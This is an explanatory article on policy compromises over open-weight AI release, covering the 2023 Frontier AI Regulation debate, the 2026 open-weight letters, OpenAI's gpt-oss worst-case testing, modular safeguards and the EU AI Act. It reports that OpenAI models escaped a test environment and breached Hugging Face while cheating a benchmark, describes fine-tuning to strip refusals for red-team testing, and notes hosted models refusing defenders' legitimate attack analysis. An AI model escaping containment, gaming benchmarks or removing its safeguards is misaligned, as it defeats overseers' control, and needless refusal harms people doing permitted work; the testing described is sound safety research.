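# Compromises Between Centralizing and Decentralizing Approaches to AI Risk

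## The two camps and the test for a compromise

Compromises between centralizing and decentralizing approaches to AI risk are laws, company policies and proposals that try to address two opposing fears at once. Some people fear that a highly capable AI system will help someone kill on a large scale or wreck critical infrastructure, or that it will escape human control, so they want to keep the most dangerous capabilities with a few closely supervised companies. Others fear that the few who hold such systems will permanently dominate everyone else, so they want to spread the capabilities and the oversight as widely as possible. These compromises include open releases that depend on test results, promises to halt once a model shows a specified ability, delayed publication, licences, emergency powers with an expiry date, public money for defence, and oversight by several bodies.

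The two labels describe leanings more than organized groups, and many people have both fears. The clearest statements of the two positions date from July 2023. One is a white paper with 24 contributors, and the other is an essay that began as a critical review of that paper.

### The fear of proliferation

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the centralizing case. Its contributors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes, and not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper defines "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. Its examples are a model that lets a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, one that produces highly persuasive disinformation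 tailored to each reader, one with unprecedented skill at cyberattack, and one that evades human control by deception. Because nobody can reliably predict which model will have such abilities, the paper calls for rules that take effect before anyone has found one that does.

They see three difficulties that set these models apart from other software. First, dangerous abilities can appear without warning, even after release, when users discover a new way to prompt the model or connect it to new tools. Second, safeguards fail because users keep finding inputs that get around them. Third, the models spread. Running a trained model costs far less than building one, which took tens of millions of dollars in 2023, so many more people can misuse a frontier model than can build it.

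The fear is that a model will develop a dangerous ability without anyone noticing, and then spread through publication, theft or imitation. Criminals and hostile governments, whom no regulator can reach, would then have that ability.

Anderljung and colleagues propose safety standards, reporting duties that show a regulator what developers are doing, and some means of enforcement, with licences as one option. They worry about overregulation and call the open release of AI models a potentially important public good. For the most capable models, however, they borrow a practice from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program keep it quiet until the maker has had time to fix it. Developers might similarly hold back a dangerous model "until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible." This is formally only a delay, but the reviewer considered whether it could ever end.

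### The fear of domination

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, answered in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that it could not. Anderljung and colleagues had thanked him, among others, for feedback. He points out that a model anyone can modify will never offer the same guarantees as one behind a company's interface, even if both come from the same training data. A rule that delays release until the two are equally safe would therefore prevent it permanently.

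Howard argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, cannot be made harmless, because anyone with full access can use it for any purpose. A regulator who insists on safe models will therefore end up keeping the models themselves from the public and permitting only a narrow service, such as a chat window. People inside the company still have the full model and can study it, alter it and use it to build the next one faster, so their lead grows. Everyone else who wants power then has a strong reason to steal the model, train a rival for about $100 million, or take over the organization that holds it. Howard expects the winners to become more powerful than any state, and he thinks society may be unable to undo the result.

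He grants that little of this matters if AI never becomes that powerful. In that case, the rules would be unnecessary and would shield some companies from competition. His objection applies if AI does become that powerful, which is the scenario Anderljung and colleagues wrote their proposals for.

Howard would regulate how AI models are used but not how they are developed. People who do harm with a model would be liable for it, operators would have to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and governments would harden that infrastructure. He rejects licences outright because the licensing board might become the most powerful body in the world. But liability only deters people who can pay damages and expect to stand trial, and the users whom the centralizing camp fears most may meet neither condition.

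Howard also maintains that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) recounted. A rule that applied only from deployment would not have covered this incident. Howard could reply that testing is a kind of use, but then regulating only use would still mean supervising developers.

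This camp also includes people who do not write open software and who worry more about government than about companies. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, treats government restriction of open models as a greater present danger, to innovation and to liberty, than the models' security risks. The commentary attributes the Hugging Face breach to the wrong company's model, but its point about state power does not depend on that. The split between fear of companies and fear of government matters for any compromise, because a strong public regulator over the AI companies might reassure people with the first fear but would alarm people with the second.

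### What open weights are, and why nobody can recall them

Most of the disagreement is about releasing a model's weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how the model behaves. With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send text and get text back. The developer can refuse a request, keep a record of it, suspend the account, correct a fault or shut down the service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines, where the developer can do none of these things. Users can also remove the developer's safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new data.

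The developer can take down the original file, but the copies remain. Anderljung and colleagues give the early example of Meta's LLaMA model. In February 2023 Meta offered the model's weights only to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, against Meta's terms. A Stanford group then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA into an imitation of ChatGPT. The group later took its model offline over cost and safety, but the code and instructions for making another stayed available.

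Open weights differ from open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose licence permits almost any use. Developers who release weights often withhold the training data and source code, as The Indian Express explained in its coverage of the 2026 dispute. Even if developers published everything, nobody can yet tell how a model will behave by reading its weights, the way a programmer can by reading code.

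A developer cannot take back a model once it is released, but can still publish a withheld model later. This is a strong reason for caution about any single release. Howard replies that many decisions to withhold add up to a concentration of power that may be just as permanent. Each camp believes that the other's approach risks a mistake that cannot be reversed.

### What 18 experts settled in 2024

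In April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, brought people from AI companies, universities and civil society to Bellagio in Italy to look for common ground. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, published the result that July over 18 signatures. They agreed on seven points:

1. Open and closed models both have a legitimate place and will coexist, though a small number of models, mostly future ones, may call for a more restrictive release.
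2. Openness is a range of choices about weights, code, data, documentation and access, and releasing weights does not by itself secure all its benefits.
3. Releasing weights tends to magnify a model's potential for good and for harm, and the harm can be irrevocable.
4. Release decisions should depend on marginal risk and marginal benefit, meaning what a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. More capable models need stricter testing.
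5. There was no compelling evidence so far that a major company had released an open model that it clearly should have kept closed.
6. Release decisions rest on imperfect information and are value judgments, so whoever makes them owes the public consistent and transparent reasons.
7. People should not confuse open models with open-source software.

This was an advance on 2023. Anderljung and colleagues could endorse the first point, and Howard could probably tolerate the fifth. The group recommended "precautionary friction" for the risky minority of models. Examples include staged release, in which a developer opens access step by step, and structured access, in which chosen outsiders get enough access for a stated purpose.

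The signatories agreed less on the questions that must be answered to make a decision. Marginal risk has to be measured against a baseline, and they left the choice of baseline to further research. If the baseline includes every model already in circulation, each release makes the next one look less risky, and a long series of small steps can add up to a risk that nobody would have approved all at once. The fifth point described the models of mid-2024, and the signatories called it tentative. Most importantly, they did not settle who should take part in release decisions, by what criteria, or with what power of enforcement. They observed that a few for-profit companies had made most such decisions until then. The seven points are followed by seventeen open questions about the benefits and risks of open release, better data, tripwires and tolerance for risk, domestic institutions, and developments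 abroad.

### The letters of July 2026

Two years later the dispute resurfaced over American policy toward China. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had announced a powerful model called Kimi K3 and planned to release its weights on 27 July 2026. Officials in Washington had earlier drafted restrictions on Chinese open models, but colleagues wary of regulation had blocked them. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the idea of a ban was gaining support again. But Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban* relayed a Politico report that senior officials had discussed the matter without seriously considering an outright ban, so it is hard to tell how serious the idea was.

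The startups moved first. In a letter on 22 July, the Little Tech Association, a new group of about 200 small technology companies, asked the White House not to cut American developers off from foreign open-weight models. Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026) describes five principles in the letter. The most important is that American developers should remain free to publish weights unless the government shows that publication itself creates a material risk and that narrower safeguards would not be enough. The association also accepted stricter requirements, in government systems and critical infrastructure, for models that foreign adversaries control. It presented a survey in which nearly half the responding founders said they ran most of their live operations on open-weight models, but nobody outside the association has checked that figure.

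Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter, appeared two days later. It initially had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. They argued that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released. But they wrote that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot see, and that having only a few closed models exposes society to single points of failure. They asked the government for more computing power for startups and researchers, shared training resources and no "premature restrictions" on open models.

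OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign the letter at first. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, remarked that these companies had the most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed within days. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and a later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270, but not Anthropic. The letter demands little enough that two companies with mostly closed models could sign it, since no signatory has to release anything. Commercial interest also partly explains who signed. Axios noted that Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, while Anthropic and OpenAI make their money by selling access to models that only they hold.

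Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. He denied ever having sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, whether or not it publishes its models' weights, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or for repression. Howard also writes about domination, but by the companies rather than a foreign state. Amodei ranks misuse and loss of control second. He asks for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of another company's model), and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

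Set side by side, the letters and the reply share more than the publicity suggested:

- Neither side wants a blanket ban on open-weight models.
- Both accept that a developer cannot withdraw or control weights after release.
- Both credit open weights with wider access, more competition and more control for customers.
- Both would deal with illicit distillation through targeted legal and commercial measures.

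Amodei disputes two claims in the letter of 24 July. The signatories think that openness helps people develop safeguards, because many researchers can examine a model and repair its faults. Amodei thinks openness is at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. The signatories rely on the history of open-source software, but that comparison is weaker than it looks because, as the Carnegie group points out, nobody can yet analyse a model as fully as code. Outside researchers learn things from open weights that they could not learn through a chat window, but they cannot push a repair to every copy already in use.

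The other disputed claim is that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Both camps found support in the Hugging Face breach. The Indian Express reported that when the company's staff tried to analyse the attack, hosted commercial models refused because of their safety rules, so the staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a capable model that nobody can switch off or censor, but weak evidence of who benefits more overall, since a model that does not refuse is just as useful to attackers. Amodei expects the balance to be least favourable to defenders in biology, and wants tests before release to settle such questions for each field.

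The underlying disagreement is about the burden of proof. The startups would let developers publish unless the government shows a material risk, while Amodei would require the most capable models to pass a test first. Both rules would allow a harmless model to be published, but only the startups' rule would allow publication when the risk is uncertain. The White House adopted neither rule. Its August 2026 AI framework relies on voluntary cooperation and does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

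### Three questions for any compromise

Because the two camps agree on so much in general terms, a proposal's usefulness depends on how it handles conflicts between their two fears. Three questions help show how it does so.

1. Does it limit access to catastrophic capability, including for actors outside the deal?
2. Does it keep control contestable and reversible?
3. When those two aims collide, who decides, and did the parties agree on that beforehand?

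The first question is hard mainly because of actors outside the deal. A company's promise binds only that company, not a foreign developer, a thief, or a stranger who fine-tunes a downloaded copy. Amodei admits his tests would have to be global to work, which means the Chinese government would have to join. The startups, arguing from the other side, similarly said that a ban on downloads would not stop Chinese models from spreading.

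Control is contestable if outsiders can challenge decisions and newcomers can compete with those who hold power. It is reversible if society can take that power back. A permanent monopoly under armed guard might do very well on the first question but would fail this one completely. Open release makes control easy to contest, but the release can't be undone.

The last question is who decides when a test gives an ambiguous result, the developer wants to publish, and a government agency wants to wait. The Carnegie group left this question open, and it was still open after the summer of 2026. Amodei's statement does not name who would set the pass mark. The startups would make the government prove its case, but Exame's account of their letter does not mention who would judge the proof. If the parties do not choose a judge before the result comes in, they only defer the conflict, and they will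 have to choose one when each already knows which answer it wants.

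## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing the worst case before releasing weights

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, after trying to make the larger one as dangerous as it could. The company had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019, and in July it had postponed this release to run more safety tests. gpt-oss is probably the clearest case so far of a developer making openness depend on a capability threshold. OpenAI had already defined the level of ability it considered dangerous. It then tested whether an attacker could push the model to that level, running most of the tests itself, and published the weights after concluding that an attacker could not.

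### High and Critical

The threshold comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on models that could cause "severe harm", meaning killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy covers three kinds of ability and sets two levels for each: High, for models that significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical, for models that create a new kind of danger.

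| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making one without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
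| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by sustaining progress at five times the 2024 speed |

OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model rated High, and during development for one rated Critical. Against malicious users, it lists refusals that hold up when users try to trick the model, monitoring that catches misuse in time, and access limited to trusted people. None of these safeguards holds once the weights are published. OpenAI can therefore sell a closed model rated High with safeguards in place, but an open model effectively has to stay below High. OpenAI faced both cases that summer, with gpt-oss as the open model and ChatGPT Agent as a closed product that it treated as High in biology.

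Under the policy, testers should also estimate everything an adversary could get out of a model, and fine-tune it themselves if the company plans to release the weights.

### Playing the attacker

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and their OpenAI colleagues (2025) pointed out that this measures the published version, while a determined attacker will use an altered one. They imagined an attacker with expertise and more than a million dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

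OpenAI first trained the larger model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of general ability. It then trained the model further to produce one version for biology, with web search and specialist material, and another for hacking, with practice problems. It did not publish either version.

Most of the biology tests are harmless stand-ins for the steps where someone trying to make a weapon is likely to get stuck, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol. For one of them, TroubleshootingBench, biologists with doctorates wrote down procedures from their own lab work that can't be found online, and twelve experts answered the questions to provide a human score. On long written questions about creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the experts' score of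 roughly 20%. The altered model scored below the experts on debugging protocols, even after extra training on that task.

OpenAI mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model of its own that it had rated below High. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and did worse on the other internal biology tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On those, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on average, and about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with web search.

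The extra training improved hacking ability very little. The team trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden string, then tested it on a harder professional set. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. No model succeeded in any of five simulated computer networks without hints. The model failed mostly because it lost track of time limits, mishandled its tools or dropped a promising approach too early, problems that have little to do with security. Repeated attempts would help an attacker somewhat. The team estimated that 367 attempts per problem would bring the success rate on the professional set to 75%. That many attempts is feasible for someone searching source code in private but likely to attract notice on a live system.

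In biology, gpt-oss performed slightly better than other open models. The altered version roughly matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, scored slightly higher than DeepSeek on one protocol test, and clearly led on TroubleshootingBench. On most tests, some existing open model matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk without significantly advancing what was possible.

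The test erred in both directions. The team altered only its own model, so it underestimated what attackers could get from rival models and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But its training sets were small and its tools simple, and an attacker who restored the biological texts OpenAI filtered out might gain more. OpenAI's own policy treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound on what people will later get out of a model.

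SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang gave feedback on the study, but only as advisers. Under the policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the company was judging itself against a changing standard with no outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. Hundreds of copies of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since, but OpenAI had assumed this would happen, so the copies don't show that its decision was wrong.

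### How a rising baseline permits more

OpenAI based part of its case for release on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of models already available. Withholding a model achieves little when an equally capable one is already free to download. The weakness of this reasoning is that each release can raise the baseline for judging the next, so a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

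A marginal rule allows a release whenever the new model exceeds the ability of the best model already in circulation by less than some tolerance *t*. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so after ten releases the public may hold a model almost 10*t* more capable than the first baseline without anyone having broken the rule. An absolute rule instead compares the new model's ability with a fixed ceiling. gpt-oss passed both kinds of test, but Wallace and colleagues saw the problem with a marginal rule and advised future developers to weigh absolute risk too.

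OpenAI's policy also contains both kinds of rule. It defines High in biology by comparison with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline doesn't change when a rival publishes a model. A separate clause lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. Fortune (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is stricter than that summary suggests, because OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, conclude that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. But the company itself decides whether it has met these conditions, and the last is easy to meet when the rival's model is open and anyone can remove its safeguards.

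Kimi K3, the Chinese model behind the letters of July 2026, shows how a baseline moves in practice. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested the model's hacking ability. Their findings appeared in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's planned release of the weights. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

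| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading US models (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known browser flaws into working attacks, average score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Tasks ending in full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Simulated attack on a company network, average steps completed out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and nobody defends the network during it. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not hinder it. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the table compares the models' abilities, not what an ordinary customer could get the American models to do.

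Suppose an American company had been waiting to release an open model as capable as Kimi K3. In early July, the model's marginal risk would have been its lead over GLM-5.2, about eight points on the first test and six steps on the third. After Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, the same model would have added nothing on these tests, even though neither its safety nor the world's defences had improved. Moonshot could therefore change the result of the company's risk assessment without having agreed to anyone's rule.

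Kimi K3 seems to fall short of High. The institutes judged that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks if given initial access, while OpenAI's definition refers to reasonably hardened targets. So the two rules still gave the same result in the summer of 2026. They will give different results when a developer publishes an open model that is clearly above the High threshold. Other developers could then release comparable models under the marginal rule. Those who follow the absolute rule would have to withhold theirs, even though the public would already have the rival's model.

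Much also depends on which models belong in the baseline. In October 2026 Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it aimed not to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. If that frontier includes closed models, the promise is weak, because a developer could keep it while publishing weights equal to the best closed system. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a closed model, partly as a rough upper limit on what attackers could already get from one by tricking it. A closed model belongs in the baseline only to the extent that attackers can use it.

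### How far open models trail

A ceiling on open release improves safety only while the strongest open models remain behind the strongest closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that the gap was between 5 and 22 months, depending on the task. The UK institute's more recent estimate, cited by The Decoder, is four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The institute's two estimates suggest that closed models' lead is shrinking, but Epoch's figure can't be used to extend that trend because it measured different things.

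Some observers think headline scores overstate the open models' abilities. Semafor's *View*, written a week after Kimi K3 came out, called the early technical verdict "kind of 'meh'" and noted that developers can easily cheat on benchmarks. It still concluded that enforcing a ban would be futile and that people should prepare for powerful models that anyone can download and run without guardrails.

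The most capable closed models have since advanced well beyond what OpenAI tested in 2025. On 5 November 2026 the company released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity, and to help develop working attacks on 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. If the institute's lag of four to seven months held here, an open model of similar ability would appear between March and June 2027. This is only a simple calculation, and Kimi K3 did not take full control in any of the 41 tasks, which is a reason to expect a longer wait. Even so, testing before release, like releasing on a fixed schedule, seems more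 likely to gain some months than to create a lasting barrier.

### Degrees of release

OpenAI had two choices for gpt-oss, to publish the weights or keep them. *Beyond the Binary*, dated July 2025 and posted as a preprint in February 2026, proposes something in between. Özcan and colleagues, who work at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, would loosen or tighten access according to the evidence that a model is safe:

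- Most models would stay open to everyone.
- For a model above a set danger threshold but with clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download the weights.
- In a sandbox, a controlled environment run for the purpose, others could experiment with a model without ever receiving its weights.
- Some future models might have no safe form of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

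Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and test methods with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. This answers the complaint that OpenAI judged itself, at least if developers accept the institutes' standards. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that the institutes have different priorities and that no common standard exists yet.

The idea of verified downloads comes from biomedical databases such as UK Biobank, which give sensitive data only to approved researchers. But with many approved recipients, a single leak turns a restricted release into an open one, as happened with LLaMA. The sandbox avoids this by keeping the weights in one place, but the model is then a closed one with better access for researchers, and whoever runs the sandbox can still shut people out. Someone must also decide whose credentials count. A university laboratory will probably pass more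 easily than a hobbyist or a startup in a poor country, the people the decentralizing camp cares about most.

OpenAI already works this way at the top of its range. It offers GPT-6 Cyber only to customers it chooses, through Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorized security work.

### Safeguards that survive modification

If a developer could remove a dangerous ability so that nobody could easily restore it, it could publish the rest of the model, which would settle much of the dispute. Teaching a model to refuse does not achieve this, as gpt-oss showed. Methods that try to erase knowledge after training have not done much better, because a little fine-tuning tends to bring the knowledge back.

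Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a more promising method. So far, filtered models have resisted tampering much better than models that people tried to clean up after training. Partial filtering may have no effect, though. OpenAI roughly halved several biological datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when they compared it with o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without this reduction.

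Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro and removed hacking-related data from the main training and the later practice environments. On the company's own test, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Nobody has verified these figures independently. If they are right, filtering lowered the model's hacking score by about a tenth, but the model still outperformed its predecessor, so the baseline for the next open release would rise anyway.

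Filtering also produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer who wants to give vetted virologists a fuller version must train a second model, which is extremely expensive at the frontier. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. The team is mainly from AE Studio, a technology company, with co-authors at Anthropic.

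GRAM adds small extra modules to each layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject, beside a large core that is always active. The output of the layer is a sum:

output = core(*x*) + *m*₁ · module₁(*x*) + *m*₂ · module₂(*x*) + …

Here *x* is the input to the layer, and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core and the virology module both process training text about virology. The module always learns from it, but the core learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so the specialist knowledge tends to collect in the module. The developer can later switch the module off for some customers, or delete it before publishing the weights.

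The team tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, using models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM nearly matched separately filtered models, and cost a fifth as much to train when the developer wanted five versions. It did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels, which matters because nobody can label everything at that scale.

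The team scored each removal by how much ordinary training a model would need to predict text on the subject as well as the trimmed model did, with 0 for a perfect removal and 1 for an untouched ability. With half the labels missing, the removed subjects still scored 0.60 under GRAM and 0.85 under filtering. In a simpler experiment with children's stories and complete labels, one deleted topic scored 0.61. Much of what remains is probably general command of language rather than specialist knowledge, and removal became more complete as the models grew. But predicting text is an indirect measure, and the team did not test whether the trimmed models could help with an actual attack.

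The simulated attackers were also weak. They had about half a million tokens (word fragments) of text to restore a deleted ability, and Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data or computing power could partly recover it, even from a filtered model. Wallace and colleagues had planned for an attacker with more than a million dollars. The largest GRAM model is also about 600 times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot places in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Nobody yet knows how well the separation survives the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

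Amodei called this work promising in his statement for Anthropic, and it comes closest of the arrangements here to one that both camps could want. It would still favour whoever holds the complete model. The knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a weapon, so it may be impossible to separate the two cleanly in some fields. In cybersecurity, removing dangerous knowledge would also hurt defenders, such as the Hugging Face staff who turned to GLM-5.2 during the July breach because they needed an open model that could analyse an attack.

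### When every frontier model is over the line

To be released openly, gpt-oss had to stay below OpenAI's High capability level. By the company's own ratings, its leading models have now reached that level, which rules them out for open release. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High in cybersecurity and then, before releasing GPT-6 Cyber, said it could not rule out Critical for Sol's successor, Astra.

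If every other frontier model is in the same position, the rule behind gpt-oss gives the centralizing camp most of what it wants from the companies that follow it, because their best models stay closed. But it doesn't constrain developers who ignore it, whose open models seem to be less than a year behind.

The decentralizing camp gets the models that fall below the risk threshold for release. These are worth having because people can run them privately, modify them and keep them whatever happens to the developer. But the threshold stays fixed while closed models improve, so the gap between what a company has and what it releases grows with each generation. This is close to the outcome Howard predicted in 2023, and a compromise that ends there mostly favors the centralizing side. Releasing a version of the frontier model with its dangerous modules deleted would narrow the gap, if users couldn't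 restore them.

The ceiling could also rise as defences improve. OpenAI worries about models that reach High in cybersecurity because they might upset the balance between attack and defence, and better-defended systems could tolerate a stronger open model. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They wrote that safe releases would then probably need new approaches, such as ways to stop users fine-tuning a model for certain tasks, along with broader investment in society's resilience. If the threshold depended on the state of those defences, the decentralizing camp would have a way to regain access, and the centralizing camp would have a reason to help pay for them. Someone would also have to certify that the defences had improved. For now OpenAI sets its own threshold, and in August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting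 the framework, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported.

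## The EU AI Act: an open-source exemption that ends at a compute threshold

The European Union, by contrast, has set a legal threshold based on training computation instead of tested ability. Under the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, developers who publish a model as open source are exempt from some of the paperwork required of closed competitors. The exemption ends once the model counts as one of the most advanced, and open and closed models then fall under the same rules. The Act presumes a model is this advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs.

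### What every provider owes

The relevant part of the Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under the working test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Uploading the weights for free download counts as placing the model on the market, wherever the company is based.

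*Article 53* of the Act gives every provider four duties:

1. Keep technical documentation, including test results, and show it to the authorities on request. The main authority is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
2. Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits.
3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
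4. Publish a summary of the training content.

Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source providers are exempt from this requirement and from the first two duties. The reasoning is that the published weights, architecture and instructions already make the model transparent. These materials reveal little about the training data, so the copyright policy and the summary are still required.

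The Commission defines "open source" strictly. Anyone must be free to obtain, use, modify and share the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research, or if it requires very large companies to get separate permission, as Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 does. The provider may still verify users' identities for security and forbid uses that seriously endanger the public. But models released under the tier that Özcan and colleagues proposed, in which only approved researchers could download the weights, would not qualify for the exemption.

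### The presumption and how to rebut it

*Article 51* creates a more strictly regulated class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to belong to this class. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

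Developers allocate computing power before a large training run, so they can usually tell in advance whether they will cross the threshold. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that they will, which may be before the model exists.

A provider can contest the presumption in the same notification by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones despite its compute, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. Evidence for the first argument can include measured or forecast benchmark scores. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the stricter duties apply while the Commission decides. Before the Commission rejects an argument, the provider can read the draft decision and respond to it. If the Commission accepts the argument, the stricter duties end, though it can reopen the case when the facts change. Safeguards are not grounds for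 exemption, because the Commission considers a dangerous model to be dangerous even with good safeguards, which the law requires its provider to have anyway.

Because the class is defined by comparison with the most advanced models, the Commission expects the level of ability needed to qualify to rise. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions society's adaptation to stronger models as another reason the class may change. A model at the frontier in 2024 might therefore leave the class two years later without having become any safer, which is also the weakness of the marginal rule in the gpt-oss case. This moving standard suits developers of open models, which usually trail the frontier, but it is less reassuring to people who worry about absolute danger.

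### The same duties for open and closed models

A provider in the stricter class must test the model, including with simulated attacks, and must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from theft and misuse. Providers of open-source models in this class must also supply the documentation, since the exemption no longer applies.

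None of this forbids publishing weights. But the duties are more burdensome for an open developer, which has to do most of the work of reducing risk before release. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market, but the order would not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

The law also does little about people who alter a model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a frontier model that is a very large amount, and removing refusals takes far less. The Commission justifies the limit partly by saying that the original provider could not foresee the effects of such a large change. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, so a careful provider would have to test a tampered version before release,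 as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The Act establishes in advance who decides, which the Carnegie group did not manage to do. The Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the law means. The Act is less clear about how to decide hard cases, because it requires providers to reduce systemic risk without specifying how much remaining risk would rule out open release.

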